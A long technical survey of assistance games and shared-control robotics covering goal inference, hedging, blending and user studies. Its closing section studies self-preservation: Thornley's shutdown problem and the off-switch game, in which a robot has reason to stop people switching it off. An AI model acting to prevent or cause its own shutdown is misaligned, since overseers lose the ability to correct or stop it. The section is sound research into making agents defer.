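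Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn, and the total rises to 51.

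The same arithmetic shows when to do this. One of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. Two paperclips lead to 92θ, and two staples to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore best when

41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92

or between about 0.446 and 0.554. The expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows about the wider range has no reason to change its own behavior, since the average θ in that range is still 0.5, so the two policies fit each other.

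The theorem proves that expert demonstrations are not always best, but not that they are much worse than teaching. In this example, teaching changes the outcome for only 11% of possible preferences and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to look for a larger effect from teaching. For the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid with good and bad areas. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. When the person acted as an expert, they went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In the paper's illustration, a person acting as a teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better after teaching than after expert demonstrations on all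 three measures.

They also varied β, the parameter in the near-rational user model that sets how careful the robot expects the person to be. The robot did best with a middle value. If it expected random behavior, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, many reward functions led to the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was right.

### Turning two players into one

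Solving games in which each player has private information is NEXP-complete in general, and the general methods take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier to solve because its only private information is θ, which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the principal a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. The principal takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator sees that action and revises the belief about θ. This POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and its best policy gives the best pair of policies in the game. Some optimal pair therefore needs nothing from the history except the current state and the assistant's belief.

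The costly part is the number of decision rules. At each step the coordinator has

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

options. With three possible pushes and two cups, there are 3² = 9 rules for the user. With ten cups there are 59,049, and the coordinator has to combine each of them with every move the robot could make.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor. A Bellman update is the step that calculates the value of a plan from the values of the plans that can follow it, working backward from the end. A plan σ for the assistant consists of an action a_R now and, for each action a_H of the principal, a further plan v(a_H). Let α_σ(s) be the value of plan σ when the world and θ are together in state s. The principal knows s, so during planning the program can work out how good each of the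 principal's actions is:

Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = sum over s′ of T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

It then assumes that the principal takes the best one, instead of listing every rule the principal could follow:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · [ the maximum over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ) ]

The choice is now only among the assistant's own |A_R| actions. The result is still optimal because the update discards only responses that the principal would not want to make. The update also works for principals who make mistakes if the maximum is replaced with an average over the principal's actions, with weights that depend on Q_H, as in the near-rational model.

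Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which a person and a robot each prepare one ingredient per step, or none, and score only if they complete the recipe the person has in mind. With two ingredients, the average solving times in seconds were:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.55 | 0.11 |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 |
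| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 |

With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger games, combining the modified update with a method that samples possible futures instead of calculating them all made it possible to solve a game with about 10¹⁰ states. In another game, a scientist steers a Mars rover during working hours and the rover drives itself for the rest of the day, without knowing which rocks the scientist values. With two steps per turn for each side on a five-by-five grid, solving this game took up to two hours.

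These games still have few goals and simple moves. In the worst case, the modified problem can be as hard as any other POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (2025) estimates that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, compared with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in its own environment.

### Teaching and being understood

Cognitive scientists distinguish between literal and pedagogic ways of acting in front of a learner. A literal person considers only the task, while a pedagogic person also considers what the learner will conclude from the action. A literal assistant assumes that the person was acting only for the task, while a pragmatic assistant assumes that the person chose the action partly to inform. Listeners make a similar assumption when they hear "I ate some of the biscuits" and conclude that some are left.

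These expectations can go on without end, since the assistant has a belief about the goal, the principal has a belief about that belief, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop the regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of behaviors in which each already fits the other. The principal is near-rational:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) is proportional to exp( β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) )

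The assistant uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to update its belief. In the joystick model, Q measured only how well the push itself served the user. Here Q is the action's value to the team, which depends on how the assistant will respond once its belief has changed. Q therefore depends on the change in belief, which depends on P, which depends on Q, so the program has to solve for them together, working backward step by step from the end of the game.

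In one cooking example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts with a strong belief that the goal is salad. On the second turn the person waits. A literal robot carries on with the salad. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same action, concludes that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup.

They then simulated a game with four recipes. The table shows how often the team made the right one.

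| How careful the person is | Literal person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps a person who chooses almost at random, because their actions carry little information, whatever they intend. The simulated person also behaved just as the robot assumed, so the percentages show what is possible when the robot's model of the person is right.

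Fisac and colleagues point out that an assistance game can have more than one equilibrium. If a person has a blue button and a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, the obvious convention is to press blue for the blue object. But pressing blue for the red object works equally well if both sides expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, although it is mathematically no better than the other.

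The model also assumes that the principal can tell what the assistant believes, and treats any misjudgment as part of the noise in the principal's choices. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead explicitly models the person's estimate of the robot's belief. The simulated person keeps a set of guesses about that belief and gives more weight to those that best explain the robot's latest move, but still chooses by the near-rational formula.

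### What a fixed policy leaves out

An assistance game differs from a hidden-goal problem mainly in that the principal can choose how to act, rather than following a fixed rule π(a_H | s, θ) that depends only on the state and the goal. If the principal in an assistance game has to follow such a rule, the principal becomes part of the environment. Only the assistant then makes decisions, and only θ is hidden from it, so the game is a hidden-goal problem with θ as the goal. Conversely, a hidden-goal problem is an assistance game in which the principal must play π. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the model of Fern and colleagues as a special case of theirs.

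T depends on the goal in the hidden-goal model but not in the assistance game, so the principal needs a separate action for each message to the assistant.

The rule π must also not depend on the assistant's belief. Malik and colleagues note that if the principal plans around how the assistant will react, each new plan for the assistant changes the principal's behavior, and the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP.

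Fixing the policy can only lower the best achievable value:

maximum over π_R of J(π, π_R) ≤ maximum over π_H and π_R of J(π_H, π_R)

The right-hand side allows every policy for the principal, including π. The two sides are equal when π belongs to an optimal pair. The inequality compares the best cases, so a real person and a real robot may not find the better pair.

Assisted teleoperation, as Javdani and colleagues formulated it, is on the left-hand side, because their user acts "without knowledge of assistance" and the program approximates the best response to that fixed behavior. This leaves out three things that users can do:

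- They can adapt to the help, for example by letting go of the stick when the robot is already going the right way.
- They can signal, by choosing the push that says most about the goal when several pushes would serve the task equally well.
- They can teach, by making a worse move now so that the robot does better later, as the person with the paperclips does.

A model can let the person adapt to the assistant without making them strategic in other ways. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant commits to a policy before each episode, such as which doors in a maze to unlock. The person sees the policy and plans a route to suit it. Nothing they do during the episode can change the policy, so they have no reason to teach the assistant within the episode. The assistant learns by changing the maze between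 episodes and comparing the routes the person takes.

Real users respond to assistance, though not always in ways that any of these models predicts. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), people drove a race car and a balancing robot with a program that stepped in to keep them safe. Some deliberately drove at the edge of what was safe to see what the program would do, but were much more cautious when driving alone. This was an informal observation, and the participants had not been told how the program would help, but their inputs were neither literal steps toward a goal nor attempts to teach one.

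### Two cups with a user who signals

In the two-cup example, only the robot moves the gripper, so a sideways push on the way to the fork does not lengthen the path. A user who wants cup L can therefore push left from the beginning.

A literal user has no reason to do this. Both cups lie beyond the fork, so the user pushes forward at each step of the approach, and the robot reaches the fork with its belief still at 0.5. If the robot turns at once, the average total penalty is 7, with 3 for the approach and 4 from there. If it waits one step for a sideways push that is correct 80% of the time, the average is 6.8, with 3 for the approach, 1 for the wait and 2.8 after that.

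If the user signals with the same 80% accuracy on each of the three steps to the fork and the robot follows the majority, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time and the average total falls to about 5.4. If the user never makes a mistake, the first push identifies the cup and the total is 5, the same as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

For this to work, the robot has to treat early pushes as signals. Under a strictly literal model, a left push before the fork is a mistake that makes no progress, and it is as likely from someone who wants R as from someone who wants L. A literal robot would therefore ignore it and reach the fork with a belief of 0.5. The program that multiplied the odds by 4 for every early left push was already treating those pushes as signals.

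If there is a third cup, M, straight ahead of the fork, a literal robot that sees a forward push still gives each cup a probability of one third. A pragmatic robot concludes that the user wants M, because someone who wanted L or R would have pushed sideways. This is the same inference as the one from the cook who waits. It is wrong if the user is literal and wants L.

A user can signal the goal without taking a longer route, even when the user's pushes move the hand. If cup L is three steps forward and two to the left on an open table, four of the ten shortest routes begin with a step to the left. A literal user who chooses among the ten at random therefore reveals the cup with the first push only 40% of the time, while a pedagogic user always does. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games in which signaling likewise carries no penalty, and prove that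 a single round of reasoning about the other player can be enough to identify the goal.

### Who has played the game with real people

A published test of the full game with live users and a physical robot is hard to find, and there may be none. *AssistanceZero* counts the 2015 arm study by Javdani and colleagues among earlier small assistance games, but the user in that study's model has a fixed policy. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) cites several shared-control papers that address part of what a fixed policy leaves out, either by modeling how users will adapt or by changing the system so that users' behavior reveals more.

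*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared assistants with human judges. Participants viewed a puzzle with doors, keys and gems online, and selected the gems they thought a person in it was after and the keys or doors that a robot should deal with. The assistant that combined the person's actions with their instructions matched these judgments best. This is evidence that the assistant interprets people much as other people do, but no participant was trying to get help from it.

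The closest thing to a live test is a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, in which 12 people each cooked with two on-screen robots. One robot used the solution to the assistance game, and the other assumed a literal person. The experimenters told participants which recipe to make. The robot moved first, and each side had two moves, so neither could finish a recipe alone. Participants played four rounds with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes.

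Overall, the first robot succeeded only slightly more often, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, though each person played only one five-recipe round with each robot. With fewer recipes there was no difference. Participants rated the game-playing robot higher on every scale, and 10 of the 12 preferred it.

The experimenters had also told participants in advance that one robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and that the other was an "observer" that would learn by watching. This may have influenced how people played and how they rated the robots. Many participants nevertheless said they behaved in much the same way with both, and one said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If that is typical, people teach without much prompting, and a robot that assumes they act literally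 will misinterpret their actions.

Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and Malik and colleagues describe the study as very preliminary. They add that two moves may have made teaching unusually easy. Someone steering a robot arm to a cup, by contrast, makes many small corrections and has to decide at each one whether to signal their goal or just steer.

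## Hedging: help that serves several goals at once

A user may need to steer for several seconds before it is clear which cup they want, and in the meantime the program has to either move the arm or hold it still. Often the program can help before it knows the goal, because the possible goals require the same first movements. If a plate holds three bites of food, for example, the fork has to point down and move closer whichever bite the user wants.

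Hedging means choosing the action with the lowest expected total cost over all the goals that the user may still have. For each action a, the program works out what reaching goal g would cost if the robot took a now, and weights that cost by its belief in g:

hedged action = the a that minimizes [ sum over g of b(g) Q_g(x, a) ]

Q_g(x, a) is the cost of a plus the cost-to-go from the position where a leaves the hand.

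### The first step toward two cups

In the two-cup example, suppose the tabletop is open, so the gripper can also step sideways from the start. Each cup is three steps forward and two to the side. The table below gives the total cost of each first action if the robot then takes the shortest route to the cup the user wants.

| First action | If the user wants L | If the user wants R | Expected cost at even odds |
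|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The hedged action is to go forward. A predict-then-act program would wait, because it has no favorite yet, and lose a step for nothing.

Hedging also differs from helping with only the most likely goal. Suppose the user has pushed left once, so the belief in L is 0.8. A program that considers only L has no reason to prefer forward to left, since both lie on a shortest route to that cup. A program that hedges also considers the other cup, so it prefers forward. A step to the left has an expected cost of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8, while the expected cost of a step forward is still 5.

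### Averaging costs and averaging motions

Hedging averages the costs of each action and then carries out one action, whereas policy blending averages the motions themselves and can combine two good motions into a bad one. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) raises this objection for vehicles that carry a person, such as powered wheelchairs in a crowd. Suppose a field of obstacles has two safe gaps, and the program prefers the right gap while the user steers for the left. If both get equal weight, the blended path runs between the gaps and into an obstacle.

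Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the program has most of the weight, it overrides the user's safe choice. If the user has most of the weight, they get little help. Trautman argues that blending commits the program to a single best path before it considers what the user is doing, so it ignores a second safe path that suits the user.

His alternative starts from a probability for every combination of a user's path h and a robot's path f. This probability is the product of three factors: how likely the user is to mean h, how safe and efficient f is among the obstacles, and how closely the two paths agree. The robot follows the f in the most probable combination. If the program takes the user's input literally and describes its own options with a single bell curve around its best path f*, the answer is exactly the linear blend:

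f = K_h h + K_R f*, with K_h = σ / (σ + γ) and K_R = γ / (σ + γ)

Here σ is the variance of the bell curve, and γ sets how loosely the robot may follow the user. Blending is therefore the special case with only one good path.

With two gaps, the result is different. Suppose the gaps are one meter to either side of the center, the program gives the right one a weight of 0.6 and the left one 0.4, and the user heads for the left one. The agreement factor shrinks exponentially with the squared distance from the user's path. If σ + γ is 0.5, the factor reduces the right gap's weight to about 0.01 and leaves the left gap's at 0.4, so the robot goes left with the user.

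Trautman proved that linear blending is in general suboptimal when either party has several good options, however one measures agreement. He ran no experiments and left open whether his method was practical. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), other researchers have since applied his method to wheelchair navigation.

Trautman's method isn't hedging in the sense used here, because it picks the most probable combination rather than the action with the lowest expected cost. Like hedging, it evaluates the motion the robot will actually make, but this protects the user only from dangers that the program's costs include. Javdani and colleagues cite Trautman's objection to blending, but the cost function on their own arm measured only distance to the target and had no term for obstacles.

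### Acting as if the goal will be clear one step later

The costs in the table above assume that the robot knows the goal as soon as it has taken its first step. This assumption is what makes hedging practical. Without it, the program has to find the best plan π, where a plan specifies how the robot will respond to anything the user might do. The robot doesn't know the goal, so it needs one plan for all of them:

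V*(x, b) = the minimum over π of [ sum over g of b(g) V_g^π(x) ]

V_g^π(x) is the expected cost of following plan π when the goal is g. Finding the minimum is intractable when positions and motions are continuous. Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, swaps the minimum and the sum:

V_HS(x, b) = sum over g of b(g) [ the minimum over π of V_g^π(x) ] = sum over g of b(g) V_g(x)

Each goal now has its own best plan, and V_g is the ordinary cost-to-go for a known goal. Only the later steps are planned as if the goal were known, so the program still has to choose its present action without knowing it. It sums b(g) Q_g(x, a) over the goals and takes the action with the lowest total, which is the rule at the start of this section.

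The swap can only make the future look cheaper than it is. For any plan π and any goal g, the best plan for that goal costs no more than π does:

V_g(x) ≤ V_g^π(x)

The inequality still holds after averaging both sides over the goals, and it holds for every π, including the best one. Therefore the approximation is a lower bound on the true cost: V_HS(x, b) ≤ V*(x, b).

At the fork, this bound is quite loose. A robot that knew the goal could reach it from there at a cost of 2, so V_HS is 2 whatever the belief. But if the goals are equally likely and the user gives one push per step that is correct 80% of the time, an optimal policy is to wait for one push and follow it, at an average cost of 3.8.

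A robot that uses hindsight optimization compares two options at the fork. Waiting costs 1 for the step and then 2, which makes 3. Moving left with belief p in L costs

2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

which is below 3 when p is above 0.75. At even odds the robot waits, although waiting is the best action for neither cup. After one push to the left, p is 0.8, moving costs 2.8, and the robot goes left.

A predict-then-act rule with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would still be waiting. The belief would take nearly two more steps on average to pass 0.9 for one of the cups, and the average total from that point would be about 4.2 instead of 2.8.

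Hedging sometimes means acting later. With the hot soup and its penalty of 100, moving left has an expected cost of 104 − 102p, and the robot waits until p is above 0.99. That takes four pushes to the left with none to the right. Under the 0.9 rule, the robot would turn after two pushes whatever the penalty, and with the soup its expected cost at that moment would be about 8. A hedging program calculates its threshold from the costs, so the threshold changes with the stakes.

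Because the approximation always assumes the goal will be known after the next step, it overrates waiting. With pushes that are correct 80% of the time, a program that calculated the real value of waiting would turn as soon as p was above 0.55, not 0.75. This makes no difference if the belief starts at 0.5, since one push moves it to 0.8. But if the user's pushes are correct only 60% of the time, the robot waits at the fork until one direction is three pushes ahead. That takes about eight steps on average and brings the total to about 11, compared with 4 for turning at random straight away.

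Javdani and colleagues chose hindsight optimization partly because a user who steers all the time gives the robot information it would otherwise have to seek. The example suggests that this argument holds only if the steering reveals enough about the goal at each step. Hindsight optimization never acts to gain information, a weakness that matters more when users' inputs are rare or ambiguous.

### Fifty updates a second

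The program still needs Q_g for every goal, and in principle this depends on what the user will do next. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user stops giving inputs now and the robot finishes the task alone, which they call "robot takes over". The assumption is false, but it removes the user model from the planning, so errors in that model can affect only the belief. It also gives the cost-to-go a closed form.

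Suppose the robot always moves toward a grasp position at a constant speed v. Adding up their distance-based cost, which levels off at α per step beyond the cutoff δ, over the remaining distance d gives

V(d) = (α/v)(d − δ/2) when d is larger than δ

V(d) = αd² / (2δv) when d is δ or less

Most objects allow several grasps (the ball in one of their illustrations has 16), and the cost-to-go for the object is the smallest of the values for its grasps. The program then moves the hand in the direction in which the expected cost falls fastest. Far from all the objects, V falls at the same rate for every goal, so the robot's push is

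push = (α/v) × [ sum over g of b(g) e_g ]

where e_g is an arrow of length 1 that points to goal g. Near an object, the push weakens in proportion to the distance, which leaves the final alignment to the user. These formulas are simple enough to allow 50 updates a second.

Hedging adds something beyond blending by confidence when the routes to several goals share a stretch or a rotation. If two cups lie 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, the sideways parts of the push cancel at even odds, and the forward part has 71% of full strength. If the hand is directly between the cups, the whole push cancels at even odds. With a belief of 0.8 in L, the push toward L has 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of full strength. In that position, as Javdani and colleagues point out, hedging is much the same as blending by confidence.

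### Three objects and two joysticks

In their first experiment, Javdani and colleagues asked ten people to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, the other moved it up and down, and a button closed it. Each person grasped each object once with the hedging program and once with predict-then-act blending. Half the participants began with each method, and the experimenters did not explain how either worked. Both programs inferred the goal in the same way, but the blending program assisted only when the hand was close to an object.

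Participants were significantly faster with hedging than with blending (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Hedging tended to save more time on trials that were slower with blending. Participants also noticed that they were faster with hedging.

The participants didn't like hedging better, though. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that they would like to use the system averaged 4.9 for blending and 4.1 for hedging. When asked to choose on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hedging), with 4 for no preference, they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant in a group of ten, but both favored blending. Participants also felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant who had learned to work faster with the hedging program said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

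Some participants let the robot do most of the work and others pushed against it, and recordings of individual trials suggest that this was related to which method they preferred. One person who preferred hedging never moved the joystick along one of the axes, because the robot was already going the right way for all three objects. Javdani and colleagues also worked out what the robot would have done for a participant who preferred blending if it had known the goal, and the participant's inputs would sometimes have opposed those movements too. So the conflict can't have come only from uncertainty about the goal. The hand-written cost function counts progress toward the nearest grasp, and this person evidently wanted to get there by another route.

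All ten participants had experience in robotics, and nine were men. Some said their preference might change with practice, but six recorded trials were too few to test this properly.

### Three bites on a plate

The second experiment was harder and closer to the daily use of an assistive arm. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 to spear food with a fork held by a Kinova Mico arm. A two-axis joystick controlled the arm's six motions in three modes. The plate held three bites, and except in the fully automatic condition, participants said aloud which one they wanted so that the experimenters could check the result. The participants brought the fork into position above the bite. The robot then speared and served it automatically, and the experimenters measured only the positioning.

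Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: plain joystick control, blending, hedging, and full automation, in which the robot picked a bite regardless of what the user wanted. One person did not understand the instructions, and another missed the blending trials because a robot finger broke, leaving 22 people for most comparisons. The table shows how hedging compared with the other methods, counting only statistically significant differences.

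| Measure | Against plain joystick control | Against blending | Against full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in spearing the bite | Higher | Higher (p just under 0.05) | No clear difference |
| Time | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| Mode switches | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Joystick input | Less | Less | More |
| Feeling of control | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Wish to use the method | No clear difference | Stronger | No clear difference |
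| Rank among the four | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |

Hedging took 18.5 seconds on average, less than the 29.4 seconds that passed before the blending program first helped. Blending assisted only 31% of the time, and by the time its confidence was high enough to help, the user had already done the tedious work of cycling through the modes to turn the fork downward. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me". Hedging turned the fork from the beginning, since all three bites needed the same rotation, and 8 of the 22 participants never changed modes with it. Several users named this early help as the most valuable part.

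This probably also explains why people preferred hedging to blending here but leaned toward blending in the grasping study, although hedging made them feel less in control in both. Picking up the canteen in the grasping study needed little rotation, and blending could supply it at the end, when the goal was obvious. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people give up control more willingly if doing so spares them mode switches.

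But the experiment doesn't show that hedging beats every predict-then-act method by this much. Part of blending's delay came from its distance rule, which would have held it back far from the plate even if one bite had been nearly certain. A program that turned the fork down in every trial and then waited might have saved much of the same time. That would be a crude, hand-coded form of hedging, and its designer would have to identify in advance what the goals had in common.

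Plain joystick control ranked higher on average than both blending and full automation, though not significantly. Full automation was the fastest method, but many people disliked it. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

When the camera got a bite's location slightly wrong, the hedging program kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. It did this because it accounted for uncertainty about which bite the user wanted but treated every bite's location as exact. Users still overcame the pull often enough that hedging had the highest average success of the four methods.

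### Four boxes to wrap

In both of these experiments the person and the program move the same hand, but hedging can also apply when a person and a robot work side by side. In their third experiment, Javdani and colleagues placed four boxes between a participant and a two-armed robot called HERB. The participant had to tie a ribbon around each box and the robot had to stamp each one. They couldn't work on the same box at once because the robot's hand got in the way of the ribbon.

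Here the robot must avoid the user's goal rather than pursue it. For each box the user might be reaching for, the program computes the cost of reaching the nearest box that would still be free, then averages these costs over its belief about the user's goal. If the user's hand is heading for one of two boxes, the robot can start toward the other two without knowing which box the user wants.

The experimenters compared this with two other methods. In one, the robot predicted the participant's goal until it was 50% confident, then committed to another box and stopped watching. In the other, it stamped the boxes in a random order fixed beforehand. They recruited 28 people from the local community and left out two who did not follow the instructions. They also excluded five more from the distance measurements because of tracking errors.

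| Measure | Hedging | Predict, then commit | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the robot to finish | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Time for both to finish | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |

The hedging robot was the slowest because it replanned continuously with a simple motion generator, while the other two methods used a motion planner and could move faster after choosing a box. But its hand never came within 8 centimeters of the participant's, the distance that counted as a collision. The robot that predicted and then committed was that close 0.44% of the time, a small but significant difference. Participants were idle for an average of 0.46 seconds with hedging and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order.

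Ratings did not differ by method, but they did depend on whether the participant had experienced a collision, which happened only with the other two methods. Javdani and colleagues expect a faster version to win people over, but they had none to test.

### Learned assistants since 2025

Since the 2015 grasping study, researchers have often trained assistants instead of writing a cost function by hand. *FlashBack* (2025) presents an assistant that doesn't explicitly predict the user's goal. It learns from expert demonstrations without goal labels and moves each of the user's actions toward what an expert might have done. It helped people with precise tasks such as inserting a charger plug. Such an assistant can correct a clumsy movement, but it has no list of goals to hedge across.

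*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the whole belief over goals is still worth using. Its program, BRACE, updates this belief by Bayes' rule, and a neural network turns the full set of probabilities into a blending weight. Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor around obstacles to a target. The learned methods compared with BRACE were DQN, trained by trial and error without an explicit belief, and IDA, which steps in only when it rates an expert program's action above the user's.

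| Method | Targets reached | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| User sets the level of assistance | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

BRACE also earned the best overall ratings. Its display highlighted the goal the program had inferred, so the display may account for some of this approval. Still, the results favor an assistant that tracks several goals over learned ones that don't.

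BRACE, however, does nearly the opposite of hedging. It begins a trial with a blending weight of about 0.28 and raises it to about 0.74 as the goal becomes clear. To justify this, Farhadi and colleagues prove a theorem that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The proof relies on the claim that help always becomes more valuable as the belief concentrates on one goal, which isn't true on the way to the fork. There, a forward step is worth exactly as much when the goals are equally likely as when the goal is certain, so there is no reason to help less. The theorem fits the situation at the fork itself, where the goals call for different motions. Farhadi and colleagues used hindsight optimization in the project only as one of the expert programs whose motions BRACE blended with the user's, not as a competing assistant.

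Other recent systems use large pretrained models to infer what the user may want. In *Casper* (2025), a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, infers the user's intention from what they have been doing. Once the model has inferred an intention, the system carries out the whole task. In a user study, it outperformed two older goal-inference methods on success, time, workload and satisfaction. *Assistron* (2026) combines Bayesian inference with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. Users rearranging objects by voice and joystick had to give input 56.5% of the time.

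*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the goals are known in advance. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene and revises the list as the situation changes. The program weights each goal by how well the user's joystick inputs match the motion it would require. If no goal fits, the program leaves the user in full control.

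Twelve people tried this system along with plain joystick control, Casper, and SAPS, which blends the user's commands with those of a vision-language-action model. Eleven liked the new system best. They complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". With the new system, success rates and completion times were about the same as with plain joystick control, but people spent less of the time steering.

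This is again predict-then-act assistance. The program gives no help until its belief in one goal is above 0.8, and after that the robot's motion counts for only a tenth of the total. The strong preference for it fits the complaints about control in the grasping study, since a user can easily override such light help. The preference also suggests that people value reduced effort even when the task takes just as long.

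None of these studies had participants use a hedging assistant, so whether Javdani and colleagues' advantage would hold against the newer systems is still unknown. The program of Fu and colleagues already does part of what such a test would require. It computes a motion for every goal on its list to judge which goal the user's input matches, then uses only the leading motion to help. To hedge, it would also need an estimate of how much extra effort each motion would cause the user if they wanted one of the other goals. For a cup on a table, Javdani and colleagues could calculate that from distance alone. For a list that includes opening an oven and wiping a plate, someone would have to supply these estimates or the program would have to learn them.

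## Deference: when the person's command or veto should win

People finished tasks sooner with the hedging arm but felt less in control, and some pushed against it. When a person and a robot disagree, the robot can defer in several ways. It can execute a command, such as turning right at the fork after a push to the right. It can yield, giving up a motion already under way when the person overrides it. It can leave a veto in place by not interfering with the person's power to override it later. A robot that stops whenever someone presses its stop button, but hides the button, yields without leaving the veto in place.

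Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* treats obeying a veto and not interfering with its use as separate requirements. He wants artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

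### How soon a blended arm yields

In policy blending, the weight α determines whether the user can override the program. Suppose the hand is directly between two cups, and the user and the program push it in opposite directions at full speed. The hand then moves in the user's direction at a speed of

(1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α

so the user wins only if α is below 0.5. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, if we ignore distance, α reaches 0.5 when the belief in the leading goal is 0.8.

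Suppose two left pushes have raised the belief in cup L to 0.94, and the user now pushes right. The belief falls to 0.80, α falls to 0.5, and the hand stands still. The hand moves right only after a second right push, which lowers the belief to 0.5 and α to 0.

A more timid rule could cap α at 0.4, so that the first contrary push always moves the hand, though only at a fifth of full speed. A more aggressive rule would let α rise sooner, which saves the user effort when the prediction is right but prolongs the struggle when it is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid and aggressive assistance in a 2013 user study, which led them to tie α to the user as well as to the prediction.

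### The off-switch game

A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when a robot would leave its switch alone anyway. In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person acts on the true value of U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

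- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U]. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is not negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between this and its best alternative:

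Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 whatever U turns out to be. The same quantity can be written as

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Waiting avoids both, so its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of the two terms. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

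The advantage of letting a rational person decide grows with the robot's uncertainty. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring adds about 0.08 to the expected value. With a standard deviation of 2, it adds about 0.40.

A robot gains from deferring only if it models the person's choice as dependent on U. If it thought the person was as likely to switch it off for a good action as for a bad one, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

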